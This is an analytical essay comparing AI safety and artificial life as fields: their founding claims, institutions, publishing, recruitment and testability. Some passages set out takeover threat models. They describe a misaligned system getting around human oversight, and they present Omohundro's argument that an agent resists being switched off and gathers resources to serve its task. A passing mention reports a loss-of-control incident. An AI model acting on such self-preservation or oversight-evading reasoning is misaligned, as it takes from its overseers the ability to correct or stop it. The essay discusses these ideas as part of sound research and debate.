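AI safety's founding claim is that people will build machines more capable than themselves, that those machines will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that the result could be human extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 survey of possible causes, describes how the last two parts of this claim might happen. A highly capable system that is not fully aligned might treat human oversight as an obstacle and get around it. It might then change the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, and people would die because the system was indifferent to their survival.

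Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds the most extreme version. In September 2025, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2025) repeated the book's insistence that the title's claim was not hyperbole and that "the default outcome is lethal", although people could still prevent it by not building superintelligence.

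A much weaker claim than MIRI's has far more support. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern neural networks, also signed it. Someone who puts the risk at 3% can sign that statement and still think MIRI is badly wrong. Critics and journalists often treat the two positions as the same.

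The critics object to different steps in the argument. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) accepts that doom is highly likely given the premises of Bostrom's book, but finds those premises anthropomorphic and says that disputing them lowers the probability. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes the "doomsayers" as the loudest of several factions and suggests asking who is speaking and what drives their views. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, sees the whole subject as speculation, part of a long tradition of bold predictions by AI researchers that he blames partly on the field's fuzzy basic assumptions.

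Grba is right about the tradition, and AI safety's predecessors belong to it. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine was more likely than not to exist before the end of the 20th century. Around 2001, Yudkowsky's institute guessed that its team would build a smarter-than-human AI by 2020 at the latest, and probably around 2010. Both predictions were wrong. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His prediction looked rash for twenty years, but it no longer does.

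More recent forecasts have tended to underestimate progress instead. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that if programs for the board game Go kept improving at the same rate, they might beat the world's best player in about a decade. It took about two years. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave an AI at least a 16% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, gave it 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025.

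By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. These examples are not a random sample of forecasts, and no machine yet outdoes people at everything. But the 2014 objection that AI safety's machines were science fiction has turned out to be wrong. Artificial life has had no comparable luck. AI safety was lucky in a sense, because people trying to build useful products did most of the work that made its forecasts come true.

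Progress in capabilities supports only the claim that people will build such machines, not that the machines will escape control, let alone that everyone will die. There is some evidence about control. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter for August 2026 covered a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI and a request from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies for an option to slow down. The incident was still far less serious than extinction.

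The extinction claim usually has no date. It is conditional on someone building a certain kind of machine. It therefore has no deadline to miss, and if it came true, nobody would survive to confirm it. Sceptics can reasonably complain that such a claim is hard to refute. The practical answer is to derive smaller claims from it that have dates or can fail in an experiment, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did with the Olympiad. Their forecasts provide little evidence about extinction, but they let other people see whose picture of AI progress was closer.

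### What went wrong for cryonics and nanotechnology

The order in which a field's advocates do things after making a big claim may matter as much as the claim itself. Muehlhauser found the same sequence in two fields that grew very slowly, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics is the freezing of people whom medicine cannot save, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. It began in the 1960s, and companies had preserved only about 250 people by the time he wrote. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build almost anything atom by atom.

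Advocates of both fields wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they got plenty of press. Many scientists in the neighbouring disciplines, cryobiology and chemistry, resented seeing an idea with no compelling evidence get more attention than their own research. Some also wrongly suspected that it was getting large sums of money. The advocates made matters worse by dismissing these scientists, the people they most needed to recruit.

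Scientists then excluded both the cryonicists and Drexler. According to one history, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed the bylaws of their professional societies to exclude cryonicists, and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. A cryonicist wrote that history, and Muehlhauser warns that it may be biased. Drexler was excluded more quietly. When President George W. Bush made the US government's nanotechnology programme permanent in 2003, it funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, and Drexler had little part in it.

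Muehlhauser doubts that any of this was decisive. He says the fields' slow growth may be "entirely explained" by the weakness of their basic claims, and that he is very uncertain whether better manners would have changed much. His doubt is serious because, if nobody can revive a frozen person, tactful cryonicists would probably have gained a few more members for their society but no more patients.

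Artificial life fits the pattern poorly. It began with a five-day scientific meeting of about thirty talks and twenty demonstrations. Langton helped write a popular magazine article about the field in spring 1988, a year before the proceedings came out, but this publicity accompanied technical work. AI safety fits better. Yudkowsky's online essays and Bostrom's bestseller both reached a wide public when the field had produced little that a machine learning researcher would have recognised as a result.

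Artificial life's founders could be rude about other disciplines, though mostly in passing. Farmer and Belin called biology as commonly practised "a parochial subject" because it covers only life on Earth. Langton joked about roomfuls of equipment and dozens of postdocs who devote their careers to perfecting laboratory gels, and he wrote that making life in a test tube would reveal little more about the range of possible life. But he also said that artificial life complements biology, and he was harsher about AI, which he accused of an "initial infidelity" to nature that later caused it trouble. He seems to have been partly right, since AI did recover, but by returning to neural networks.

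The sharpest criticism in AI safety concerns conduct. MIRI accuses the leading AI companies of recklessness, not bad science, for "explicitly rushing" to build superintelligence. If anything, MIRI credits their engineers with more ability than many sceptics do.

The comparison with cryonics breaks down altogether over exclusion. Biologists never organised against artificial life. Most of them ignored it, which may be worse for a field, since a boycott at least shows that someone is paying attention. Academics did keep their distance from AI safety for years. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to what one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". But she also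 said that safety is now a very hot topic in computer science departments. AI safety thus made the same opening mistake as cryonics, if it was a mistake, and largely escaped exclusion, which supports Muehlhauser's doubt. The obvious difference is that the machines AI safety had warned about started to work, while cryonics has not revived anyone.

### When the founders move on

Langton was close to indispensable as a founder. In the preface to the first workshop's proceedings, he recalled that he used to find interesting work almost by accident, often in obscure journals. *An Artificial Life Anthology* (2026) quotes his account of the "profound relief" at the workshop as people who had been working alone discovered one another. Farmer left Los Alamos in 1991 to start a company that applied forecasting methods to financial markets. Langton left the Santa Fe Institute in the late 1990s, gave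 up artificial life and has published no research since. His last project there was Swarm, a set of software tools for simulating many interacting individuals, which a non-profit group took over in 1999.

Langton left at about the time that mentions of artificial life in books peaked. The timing doesn't show that his departure stalled the field, since he may have left because it had already stalled. The conference and the journal continued without him, which is to his credit as an organiser, but the field didn't find another leader with his ability to make outsiders care about it.

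MIRI stayed in AI safety but stopped doing the work it was known for. It had already turned from building AI to studying the risks, in 2005 according to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site. After nearly two decades of technical research, MIRI acknowledged that its main research initiative had "largely failed". In 2024 it announced a new priority, public communication and policy change. MIRI's newsletter explained that its leaders had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. That May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the objective as persuading the major powers to shut down such development worldwide.

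When MIRI posted its new strategy on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader praised the humility of "one of the original and most prestigious alignment research orgs". Another asked whether people hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about alignment could become campaigners. Later that year, in a discussion started by Roko (2024), a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". By December 2025 MIRI said that two teams, communications and governance, carried out its work towards an international halt. That month it ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million, and reported $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money.

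AI safety depended less on its founders than people sometimes suppose. MIRI, the organisation that started the field, said publicly that the field's central problem would probably not be solved in time. Alignment research kept growing because by 2024 most of it was happening elsewhere, at AI companies and at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. When MIRI left technical work, the field lost one approach, the mathematical theory of agents, which few other groups had been pursuing.

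Langton went quiet, whereas Yudkowsky has a bestselling book and a communications team. Outsiders who hear about AI safety from MIRI may judge every researcher in the field by the claim that everyone will die, including those who think the risk is small and look for bugs in a model's training. In that sense, AI safety's founders still influence their field's reputation, while artificial life's founders stopped doing so long ago. The claim could also help more moderate researchers, because a frightening position at one end of a debate can make the people in the middle look reasonable.

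### Who vouched for the claims

Endorsements from famous people are among the easiest ways for a field to gain standing. Early praise for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came largely from business. Gates and Musk praised it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "well-worth a read", according to a critical essay in Public Seminar (2026). In 2022 Musk linked to a paper by Bostrom on what is lost by delaying humanity's spread through space, and called it "likely the most important paper ever written". The essay objects that billionaires are admiring researchers at institutes that billionaires fund. A donor's endorsement is indeed weak evidence, since the praise and the money come from the same prior conviction.

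Endorsements of the extinction claim carried more weight when they came from eminent computer scientists, who were risking their reputations among colleagues. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded a centre for safe AI at Berkeley in 2016. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Bengio has become one of the field's leading spokesmen. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026), a critical review of the assumptions behind the extinction claim, notes that he was chosen in 2024 to chair a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI. These endorsements don't make the claim true, and LeCun, who has the same credentials as Hinton and Bengio, rejects it. But they reduced the professional risk of agreeing with it, because a doctoral student who worries about extinction can now cite the people who invented the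 methods she uses.

Artificial life also had eminent supporters. Richard Dawkins contributed a chapter to the first proceedings about his "biomorphs", branching figures on a screen that evolve as a person picks favourites to breed from. Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate in physics, gave Farmer and Belin their platform. But neither contribution amounted to saying that a program is alive. No biologist backed the strong claim the way Hinton backed warnings of extinction risk, and a physicist's approval would not have impressed many biologists. The field had more influence in AI than in biology. The Gradient names Hinton among the deep learning pioneers whom artificial life researchers influenced, and the researcher it mentions is Inman Harvey.

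### Harvey's argument about motives

Harvey disagrees with Hinton about the danger, for reasons that come from artificial life. His 2024 article, *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, divides the history of AI into two traditions. One treats thinking as computation with symbols, and the other, inspired by cybernetics and artificial life, tries to copy how living things adapt. Harvey thinks the second tradition supplied the techniques behind deep learning, but that people still follow the first in thinking about what AI is for. They build tools for humans to use, and a tool has no agency or motives of its own. If such systems do harm, he argues, only their users are to blame, because "the robots could not care less".

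His subtitle, *Mortality and Existential Risk*, makes a connection that is familiar in theoretical biology. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, an article on why living things differ from computers, states it explicitly. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so some things are good for it and others bad. This gives it goals of its own, whereas an algorithm has only the purposes that people give it. On this view, a program has nothing to lose by being switched off, and so no reason to prevent it.

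People who worry about AI risk can reply without assuming that AI has lifelike motives, using an argument Steve Omohundro set out in 2008. Suppose a company tells a very capable AI agent to keep a website running. If someone turns the agent off, the website may go down, so a plan in which the agent stays on will usually score better than one in which it doesn't. Extra money and computers would also help with this task and almost any other. The agent protects itself and acquires resources because these are useful steps towards what it was told to do, not because it fears death or enjoys power.

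Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". *Moral zombies*, an article on whether algorithms can be moral agents, objects to the word because it suggests that a machine feels a pull as people do. The objection is fair, but it doesn't refute the argument. The same article allows that algorithms might find new and more efficient ways of doing what their designers intended, and the danger lies in these new ways, which the designers may not have thought of. Harvey's remark that robots could not care less is close to what AI safety researchers fear, since in their scenario people die through a machine's indifference.

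Harvey has a stronger case about responsibility. Talk of robots taking over can draw attention away from the people who build and release these systems. But we can know whom to blame for an accident without knowing whether anyone could have stopped it once it began. People still disagree about whether real AI systems pursue goals consistently enough for Omohundro's reasoning to apply to them, and researchers can now investigate that on working models.

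In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini takes a position between the two. He agrees that current systems pursue only goals that someone else assigns, and he thinks an intelligence explosion is the wrong thing to fear. He thinks the more plausible threat is a digital system with the kind of agency organisms have, which wouldn't need to be very clever. If he is right, Harvey's reassurance would hold only until artificial life succeeded, because a program that had truly evolved to survive would have something to lose by being switched off.

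## Publishing and recruiting outside the established discipline

An article about whether a computer program can have something to lose doesn't clearly belong in biology or machine learning. Biologists would probably want to see an organism, and machine learning researchers an experiment. In both artificial life and AI safety, people with work like this started their own venues instead of waiting for an established discipline to accept it. A separate venue lets them publish unorthodox work, get to know one another and come to agree on what good work looks like. But the experts most likely to notice a mistake, or to remember that someone tried the same thing ten years ago, may never read what it publishes.

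### From draft to publication

Artificial life researchers built conventional institutions almost immediately. Ray presented Tierra at their second workshop, in 1990, and Langton, Farmer, Rasmussen and the biologist Charles Taylor edited the volume that included his paper. All four already belonged to the field, so Ray did not have to persuade them that evolution inside a computer was worth studying. The journal Langton started in 1993 works like most academic journals, except that most of its referees are artificial life researchers.

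Publication was slow, with papers from the September 1987 workshop not appearing until 1989, but it gave authors a line on their CVs that a university could count. The journal is also indexed in MEDLINE and the Zoological Record, where biologists look for papers, so those interested in artificial life could easily find it. But authors rarely got a biologist's opinion before publication. A referee from inside the field could check that a simulation worked as its author described, but might not notice that its account of genes was decades out of date. Rocha makes roughly this complaint about recent conference papers.

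Publication is less orderly in AI safety. A researcher can post an idea about alignment on LessWrong the same afternoon, without an editor's approval. Readers vote on it and argue in the comments, often within hours. The Alignment Forum is more selective. To join, researchers must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and according to Transformer, working on alignment for a living is not enough. Authors on these sites mostly earn reputation, which matters because some readers hire researchers and award grants.

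If the idea holds up, the researcher may turn it into a paper for arXiv, a website where scientists post work before peer review. Moderators check that a submission looks like research but don't check whether it is right. Employees of AI companies often publish on their employer's website, after colleagues, lawyers and communications staff have approved the text. Machine learning conferences use anonymous referees, many of whom have submitted papers themselves, and accept 20% to 30% of papers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. An accepted paper helps its author get a university job, but by then its findings are often already known. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, said that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter.

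Publishing in artificial life looked much more like that of a normal science than publishing in AI safety did. Artificial life had a peer-reviewed journal six years after its first workshop, while AI safety went without one of its own for about 25 years. If informal publishing were what kept a field at the margins, AI safety should be the more marginal of the two. Machine learning researchers had largely given up on journals themselves, which helped AI safety because posting a preprint did not mark anyone as an outsider.

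### A community and its critics

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), the social scientist Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors examined how AI safety's separate institutions are connected. They analysed four places where the community's members form their ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups included effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. They describe recruiting people and producing research as reinforcing each other.

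Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student whose concern about AI, choice of career and standards for judging research all come from the same community. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people debate how AI will shape the future. These discussions persuade her to work on AI risk, so she takes a job building language models at a tech company and reads safety papers on the forums in her spare time.

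That is a fair description of how the community holds together, but it doesn't show that the community is wrong. A chemistry student also learns what a good experiment is from people who may later hire her. The problem would have to be that AI safety's members hear too little from anyone else. Ahmed and colleagues point out that members have spread through the tech industry, universities and policy organisations, and see this as a source of the community's influence. It also gives more people who don't share the community's assumptions a chance to argue with its members.

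The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors, who think a small group of industrialists limits what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. So some of AI safety's critics also publish elsewhere because they think computer science excludes them.

In *Publish or perish* (2023), a LessWrong post, David Krueger made a complaint from much closer to the field. He recounted urging safety researchers outside universities to publish in machine learning venues. They replied that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When Krueger said that strangers might have valuable expertise, they agreed but said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. He told them to learn, or to hire someone who could, and they said that they were too busy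 and that nobody wanted to. He concluded that the problem was incentives, and that perhaps funders should pay only for work that outsiders can follow.

Krueger also offered a cynical explanation, that staying out of journals creates a moat around your research. Anyone interested in the topic has to come to you, and no better-qualified rival shows that you are wrong. Several readers objected that forum posts are free to read, whereas many journals charge, and that other people can more easily take credit for an idea that appears only on a forum. The moat theory seems weak as an account of people's motives. Krueger answered that he wasn't accusing anyone of planning it. Researchers who avoid journals because the paperwork is dull still end up with less competition.

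His account is a stylised version of a few conversations, so we cannot infer from it how common these attitudes were. A later commenter on the post wrote that the community had moved a good deal towards academic publishing in the two years since.

### Rediscovering known methods

The best evidence that isolation did some harm comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a neural network. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the problem to a historical accident. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term in 2020 for research on networks that recognise images. This research departed from the usual method of highlighting the pixels that most affected the network's answer. The following year the work moved to language models, where researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been doing something similar since about 2016. They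 had held a popular workshop on it since 2018, and their main conference had added a track for it in 2020.

The newcomers mostly didn't know this. Until mid-2023, people in mechanistic interpretability shared most of their results on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication altogether because they feared it would help people build more dangerous AI. The newcomers may have taken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, when most of those researchers didn't know the community existed.

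The newcomers drew complaints once they started publishing at conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP researcher at the Technion in Israel, said that one paper ignored about five years of work on its topic, including direct precedents. Nanda's popular guide to the field credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, a technique that replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another input to see whether the output changes. Two other groups had used the technique in 2020.

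Researchers who overlook earlier work may credit the wrong people, which is unfair, but they do more harm to the science if they repeat old mistakes. Another NLP researcher, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". A probe is a small program trained to read information, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal activity. NLP researchers had found that without careful controls, a probe could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network. Someone who reinvents probing without reading that research can easily make the same mistake.

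Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, and much of their evidence of irritation comes from social media. They still give the newcomers credit. Earlier researchers had described individual components of language models that behave predictably, but the newcomers showed how pairs of these components work together to continue a repeated pattern, which excited NLP researchers too. The new community also brought money and students, and NLP researchers increasingly adopted its label for their own work. Saphra and Wiegreffe write, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza". They found that the newcomers now submit to general machine learning conferences but still largely avoid specialised NLP venues, where reviewers would be best placed to spot a rediscovery.

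Rediscovery annoys people who are working on the same problem. Few biologists read artificial life research, so they had much less occasion to complain about it on these grounds.

### Is peer review worth the wait?

Many safety researchers reply that academic review is too slow and often not very good. Hobbhahn, speaking to Transformer, compared three months of work on the most advanced AI to "three years in the rest of the world". Someone who expects AI to match human abilities within two years will not want to wait a year for peer review. Reviewing a technical paper is also hard, unpaid work, and overworked academics increasingly use ChatGPT to do it. The organisers of ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, extended their ethics statement to condemn this.

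One reader of Krueger's post had just moved from neuroscience to writing on LessWrong and called the wait for peer review "an insane slowdown". This reader also said that experts discuss journal submissions in private, while everyone can learn from their discussion of a blog post. Another reader had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it, and thought that far more neuroscientists knew of the work than would have if the same effort had gone into journals. Neuroscientists sometimes told this person that only their collaborators and referees had read their papers so closely before.

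A third participant replied that few people in the community make that much effort to reach outsiders. The participant added that it is easy to believe you are making progress on something that referees would quickly recognise as a duplicate.

Peer review is slow, which is a strong argument against it, and forum comments can be excellent. But those comments come only from people who use the forum, and most of the people who knew the earlier work on interpretability didn't.

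### A journal at last

In March 2026 Dan MacKinlay, Jess Riedel and their collaborators announced a peer-reviewed journal for alignment. In *An Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) said they wanted work that needs more rigorous checking than a blog post gets but is unlikely to be accepted by a machine learning conference, for example because it doesn't improve a score on a standard test. They hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

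The Alignment Journal's founders plan to pay referees, probably $500 to $2,000 per review. Under the draft pay scale, a referee would earn $100 plus $20 a page, and twice that if the review is excellent. Referees would also earn $100 for each week the review arrives ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered in two weeks with the summary, would earn $1,500. The founders admit that other academics might see this as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money, and that some government employees could not accept the payment.

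By September the Alignment Journal had an editorial board that included professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London. Its advisers included Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in mathematics that year and works on safety at OpenAI. The editors had begun inviting papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. They want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as theorems and precise conceptual arguments. They expect to reject without review most papers that report tests on current models.

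So the journal is mainly for the theoretical part of alignment, which is also the part most like artificial life. If it stays small and uses its own referees, its papers could end up much like those in *Artificial Life*, respectably published but read by few people in the neighbouring disciplines. The founders seem aware of this danger, since they intend to recruit many referees from outside alignment. It is not yet clear whether busy mathematicians and economists will agree to referee, even for $1,500.

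In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie (2026) of Lancaster University argues that the field also needs its own rules of evidence. Most machine learning researchers try to show what a system can do on average, but safety researchers have to show what it won't do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time may still fail in the one case that matters. Navaie proposes eight principles, including independent verification of important claims. Journals, funders and laboratories could score papers against these principles. Researchers with dangerous or commercially sensitive results could disclose less, at one of four agreed levels.

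Navaie also checked ten alignment papers against five simple markers of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With only ten papers and one person scoring them, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The bigger problem is that a paper with a new result can hardly cite a replication of it, because nobody has had time to do one. A more informative study would check how often other groups have repeated alignment papers from three years ago, and do the same for ordinary machine learning papers.

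### Where the recruits went

Artificial life never had a large training programme of its own. The closest equivalent was the Santa Fe Institute's summer schools, which covered complex systems in general, from immune systems to financial markets. *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent* (Li Vigni, 2025) reports, based on the institute's records, that more than a thousand students attended between 1988 and 2010, or about 45 a year.

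Nobody seems to have tracked where the summer schools' students went. Li Vigni visited complexity institutes in Europe and the United States and found that some of their doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers had attended the schools. By 2012 there were more than sixty such institutes worldwide. They are easy to start because they need little more than office space. But most have only a few permanent members and many visitors, so they could not offer many people a career.

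They also had almost no laboratories, which Li Vigni attributes partly to the funding and location of the Santa Fe Institute, artificial life's main home. The institute's founders, mostly senior physicists, had imagined a huge campus with facilities for every discipline, but they could not raise enough money for it. In the 1990s the institute moved to a small site in a residential area on the edge of town. The neighbours and local authorities opposed any equipment that might be hazardous, so researchers there could model living things but not grow them.

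This probably hurt artificial life researchers when they looked for jobs. Biology departments usually expect the people they hire to run a laboratory or do fieldwork, and a graduate who had only written simulations would have looked like a computer scientist. Many found posts in computing, where both of the journal's current editors made their academic careers. Ray was an exception, but he already had his post as an ecologist when he took up artificial life.

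AI safety's best-known training programme is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. Applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. The summer 2026 programme was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists some of the groups fellows could work with: Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and three non-profits, but no university. MATS has since moved to three programmes a year.

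MATS says it has trained more than 450 researchers, and that 80% of those who finished before 2025 now work in AI safety or security. An earlier figure is similar, but it also comes from MATS, which surveyed alumni of its first four rounds in 2024. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of respondents were doing alignment research. Only 72 people answered, 46% of those eligible, and people who have left a field are less likely to fill in its surveys. But even if everyone who didn't answer had left, about 36% of eligible alumni would still have been doing alignment research, which is a good result for a short course in a young field.

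Three alumni told MATS that they were working on AI capabilities rather than safety, and two of them were helping to train new models at Anthropic. Artificial life researchers never had to worry about losing people this way, because no company was building what they studied.

### How far each field got into the mainstream

Safety research has quickly entered machine learning's main conferences. In 2019 the three largest, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, accepted nine papers on AI safety, or 0.3% of the total. In 2023 they accepted 101. In 2026 the figure was already 999, or 8.3%, before NeurIPS took place. A language model produced these counts by classifying almost 56,000 papers from their titles and abstracts. People could reasonably dispute many of its decisions, but no plausible change in the definition of AI safety would remove a rise of that size. Another count, *I had Claude read every AI safety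 paper since 2020*, started from about 350 known papers, followed citations outwards, and reached nearly 4,000.

Most of the growth came from people outside the movement. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a visible link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with about one in six in 2026. Some links are easy to miss, but the trend suggests that ordinary machine learning researchers have taken up the subject, which is how successful movements end in Frickel and Gross's account.

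Machine learning researchers have taken up the safety problems they can run experiments on, but the field's older and more speculative work still appears mostly on forums. Of about 2,300 conference papers on safety since 2019, 657 were on interpretability and 457 on training models to behave as intended. Only 27 were on the mathematical theory of agents that MIRI used to pursue, and eight were on strategy and forecasting.

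It is harder to say how many professors work on AI safety. Saphra, who was about to become one at Boston University, told Transformer that universities have plenty of students who want to study it. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that 71% worked in academia. But they deliberately included people who work on ethics and governance, and only about a third of the respondents did mainly technical research, so the figure may not hold for the community that formed around catastrophic risk. The technical researchers collaborated less with other disciplines and placed less value on studies of human subjects, which suggests that the field may now be insular less toward computer science than toward disciplines such as psychology.

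Artificial life had nothing like this success in biology, although some of its work did reach biologists. In 2003 *Nature*, one of the most prominent journals in which biologists publish, carried an experiment by Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and two colleagues on how complex features evolve. They used Avida, a program descended from Tierra. But Lenski was already famous among biologists for a bacterial experiment he had begun in 1988, so he did not need artificial life's institutions to get their attention.

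## What each field can test

Lenski had an empirical hook, which most artificial life researchers lacked. An empirical hook is an observable system that researchers can use to test a field's claims and whose behaviour outsiders already care about. When researchers test a prediction about the system that could turn out to be wrong, outsiders have to deal with the result whatever they think of the field.

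Biologists can test theories of adaptation on bacteria. Rocha's Binghamton University notes mention a 2007 experiment on how often mutations help *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Helpful mutations were much more frequent than biologists had thought, so anyone whose theory relied on the old figure had to revise the theory or find fault with the experiment.

### Tierra's parasites

Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, is a fair place to look for an equivalent in artificial life, because Ray did not design its most interesting results. He began with a single program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000. The program found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then got its own share of processor time and did the same. Ray (1991) reports in *An Approach to the Synthesis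 of Life* that about 375 programs soon filled the memory to the limit he had set. From then on, a routine called the reaper deleted programs to make room, generally starting with the oldest, though programs that made many errors moved up the queue.

Ray also made copying unreliable, with roughly one random change for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. One change could produce a parasite. The original program used short patterns of instructions as markers, and a single altered bit could turn the marker for its copying routine into the marker for its end. A program with this error measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring had only the first 45 and no copying routine.

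The short program could not reproduce alone. But Ray had let programs read and run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so the short program used a neighbour's copying routine. Because it had barely half as much code to copy, it competed very well against the programs it depended on.

Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved a way around it. "Hyper-parasites" evolved later. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they took control of its processor and made it copy them instead of itself. They drove the parasites extinct. In the closely related population that remained, some programs could reproduce only in groups, which cheaters soon invaded. All of these programs descended from one that Ray had written just to debug his software.

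A biologist could enjoy Tierra's results but not use them. Biologists already knew about parasites, immunity and cheating from nature, so finding them in Tierra contradicted nothing they believed. It also didn't help anyone predict how quickly a real parasite would get past a real host's defences.

Ray did have a larger goal that biologists could have compared with nature. He wanted to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution in which dozens of major animal groups appeared. He admitted that his first results fell far short of it, but he called the evolution in Tierra open-ended, meaning that it could keep producing new things indefinitely. However, novelty in Tierra eventually levelled off. That negative result might have interested biologists if anyone could have identified which feature of nature Tierra lacked. But the cause might have been too little memory,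 runs that were too short or a programming language that was too limited, and no biologist's theory depended on the answer.

Artificial life researchers tried to define "levelling off" precisely. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) gave each type of organism a counter that went up by one for every time step the type existed. They tracked the number of types, the average count per type, and the activity of types whose counts had just become high enough to suggest a real advantage. To set that threshold, they ran a "neutral shadow" alongside the simulation. Births and deaths happened at the same times in the shadow, but organisms were picked at random to reproduce, so a type could last only by luck.

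The total activity is the number of types multiplied by their average count. With 100 types and an average count of 50, the total is 5,000. If the average stays at 50, the total can keep growing only if the number of types does. Bedau and his co-authors called evolution unbounded when the total kept growing in this way and successful new types kept arriving. The fossil record passed their test. Echo, a simulation by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate, kept producing useful novelties but failed because its number of types stayed within a limit.

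The work behind the test was careful and compared simulations with real data. But in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of toy models until they passed the test too. Maley called this an "underwhelming success" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the test measured. That conclusion was probably right, but it is hard to impress outsiders with a standard that has to change as soon as somebody meets it.

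### A "fact-free science"

The best-known attack on artificial life appeared in Scientific American in June 1995, in *From Complexity to Perplexity*, the journalist John Horgan's report on the Santa Fe Institute. Horgan (1995) quoted John Maynard Smith, a pioneer of mathematics in evolutionary biology who had twice spent a week at the institute. Maynard Smith called artificial life "basically a fact-free science". He said that on his last visit he was the only person who mentioned a fact, and that the others thought doing so was in rather bad taste.

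Several insiders at least partly agreed with him. Kauffman, his former student, said that he could not always tell where talk about the world stopped and "really neat computer games" began. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist and co-founder of the institute, complained of a "reminiscence syndrome", in which researchers noticed that a simulation looked like something in nature and treated it as a model of that thing, though the likeness was usually accidental. Langton responded by suggesting that science might become more "poetic".

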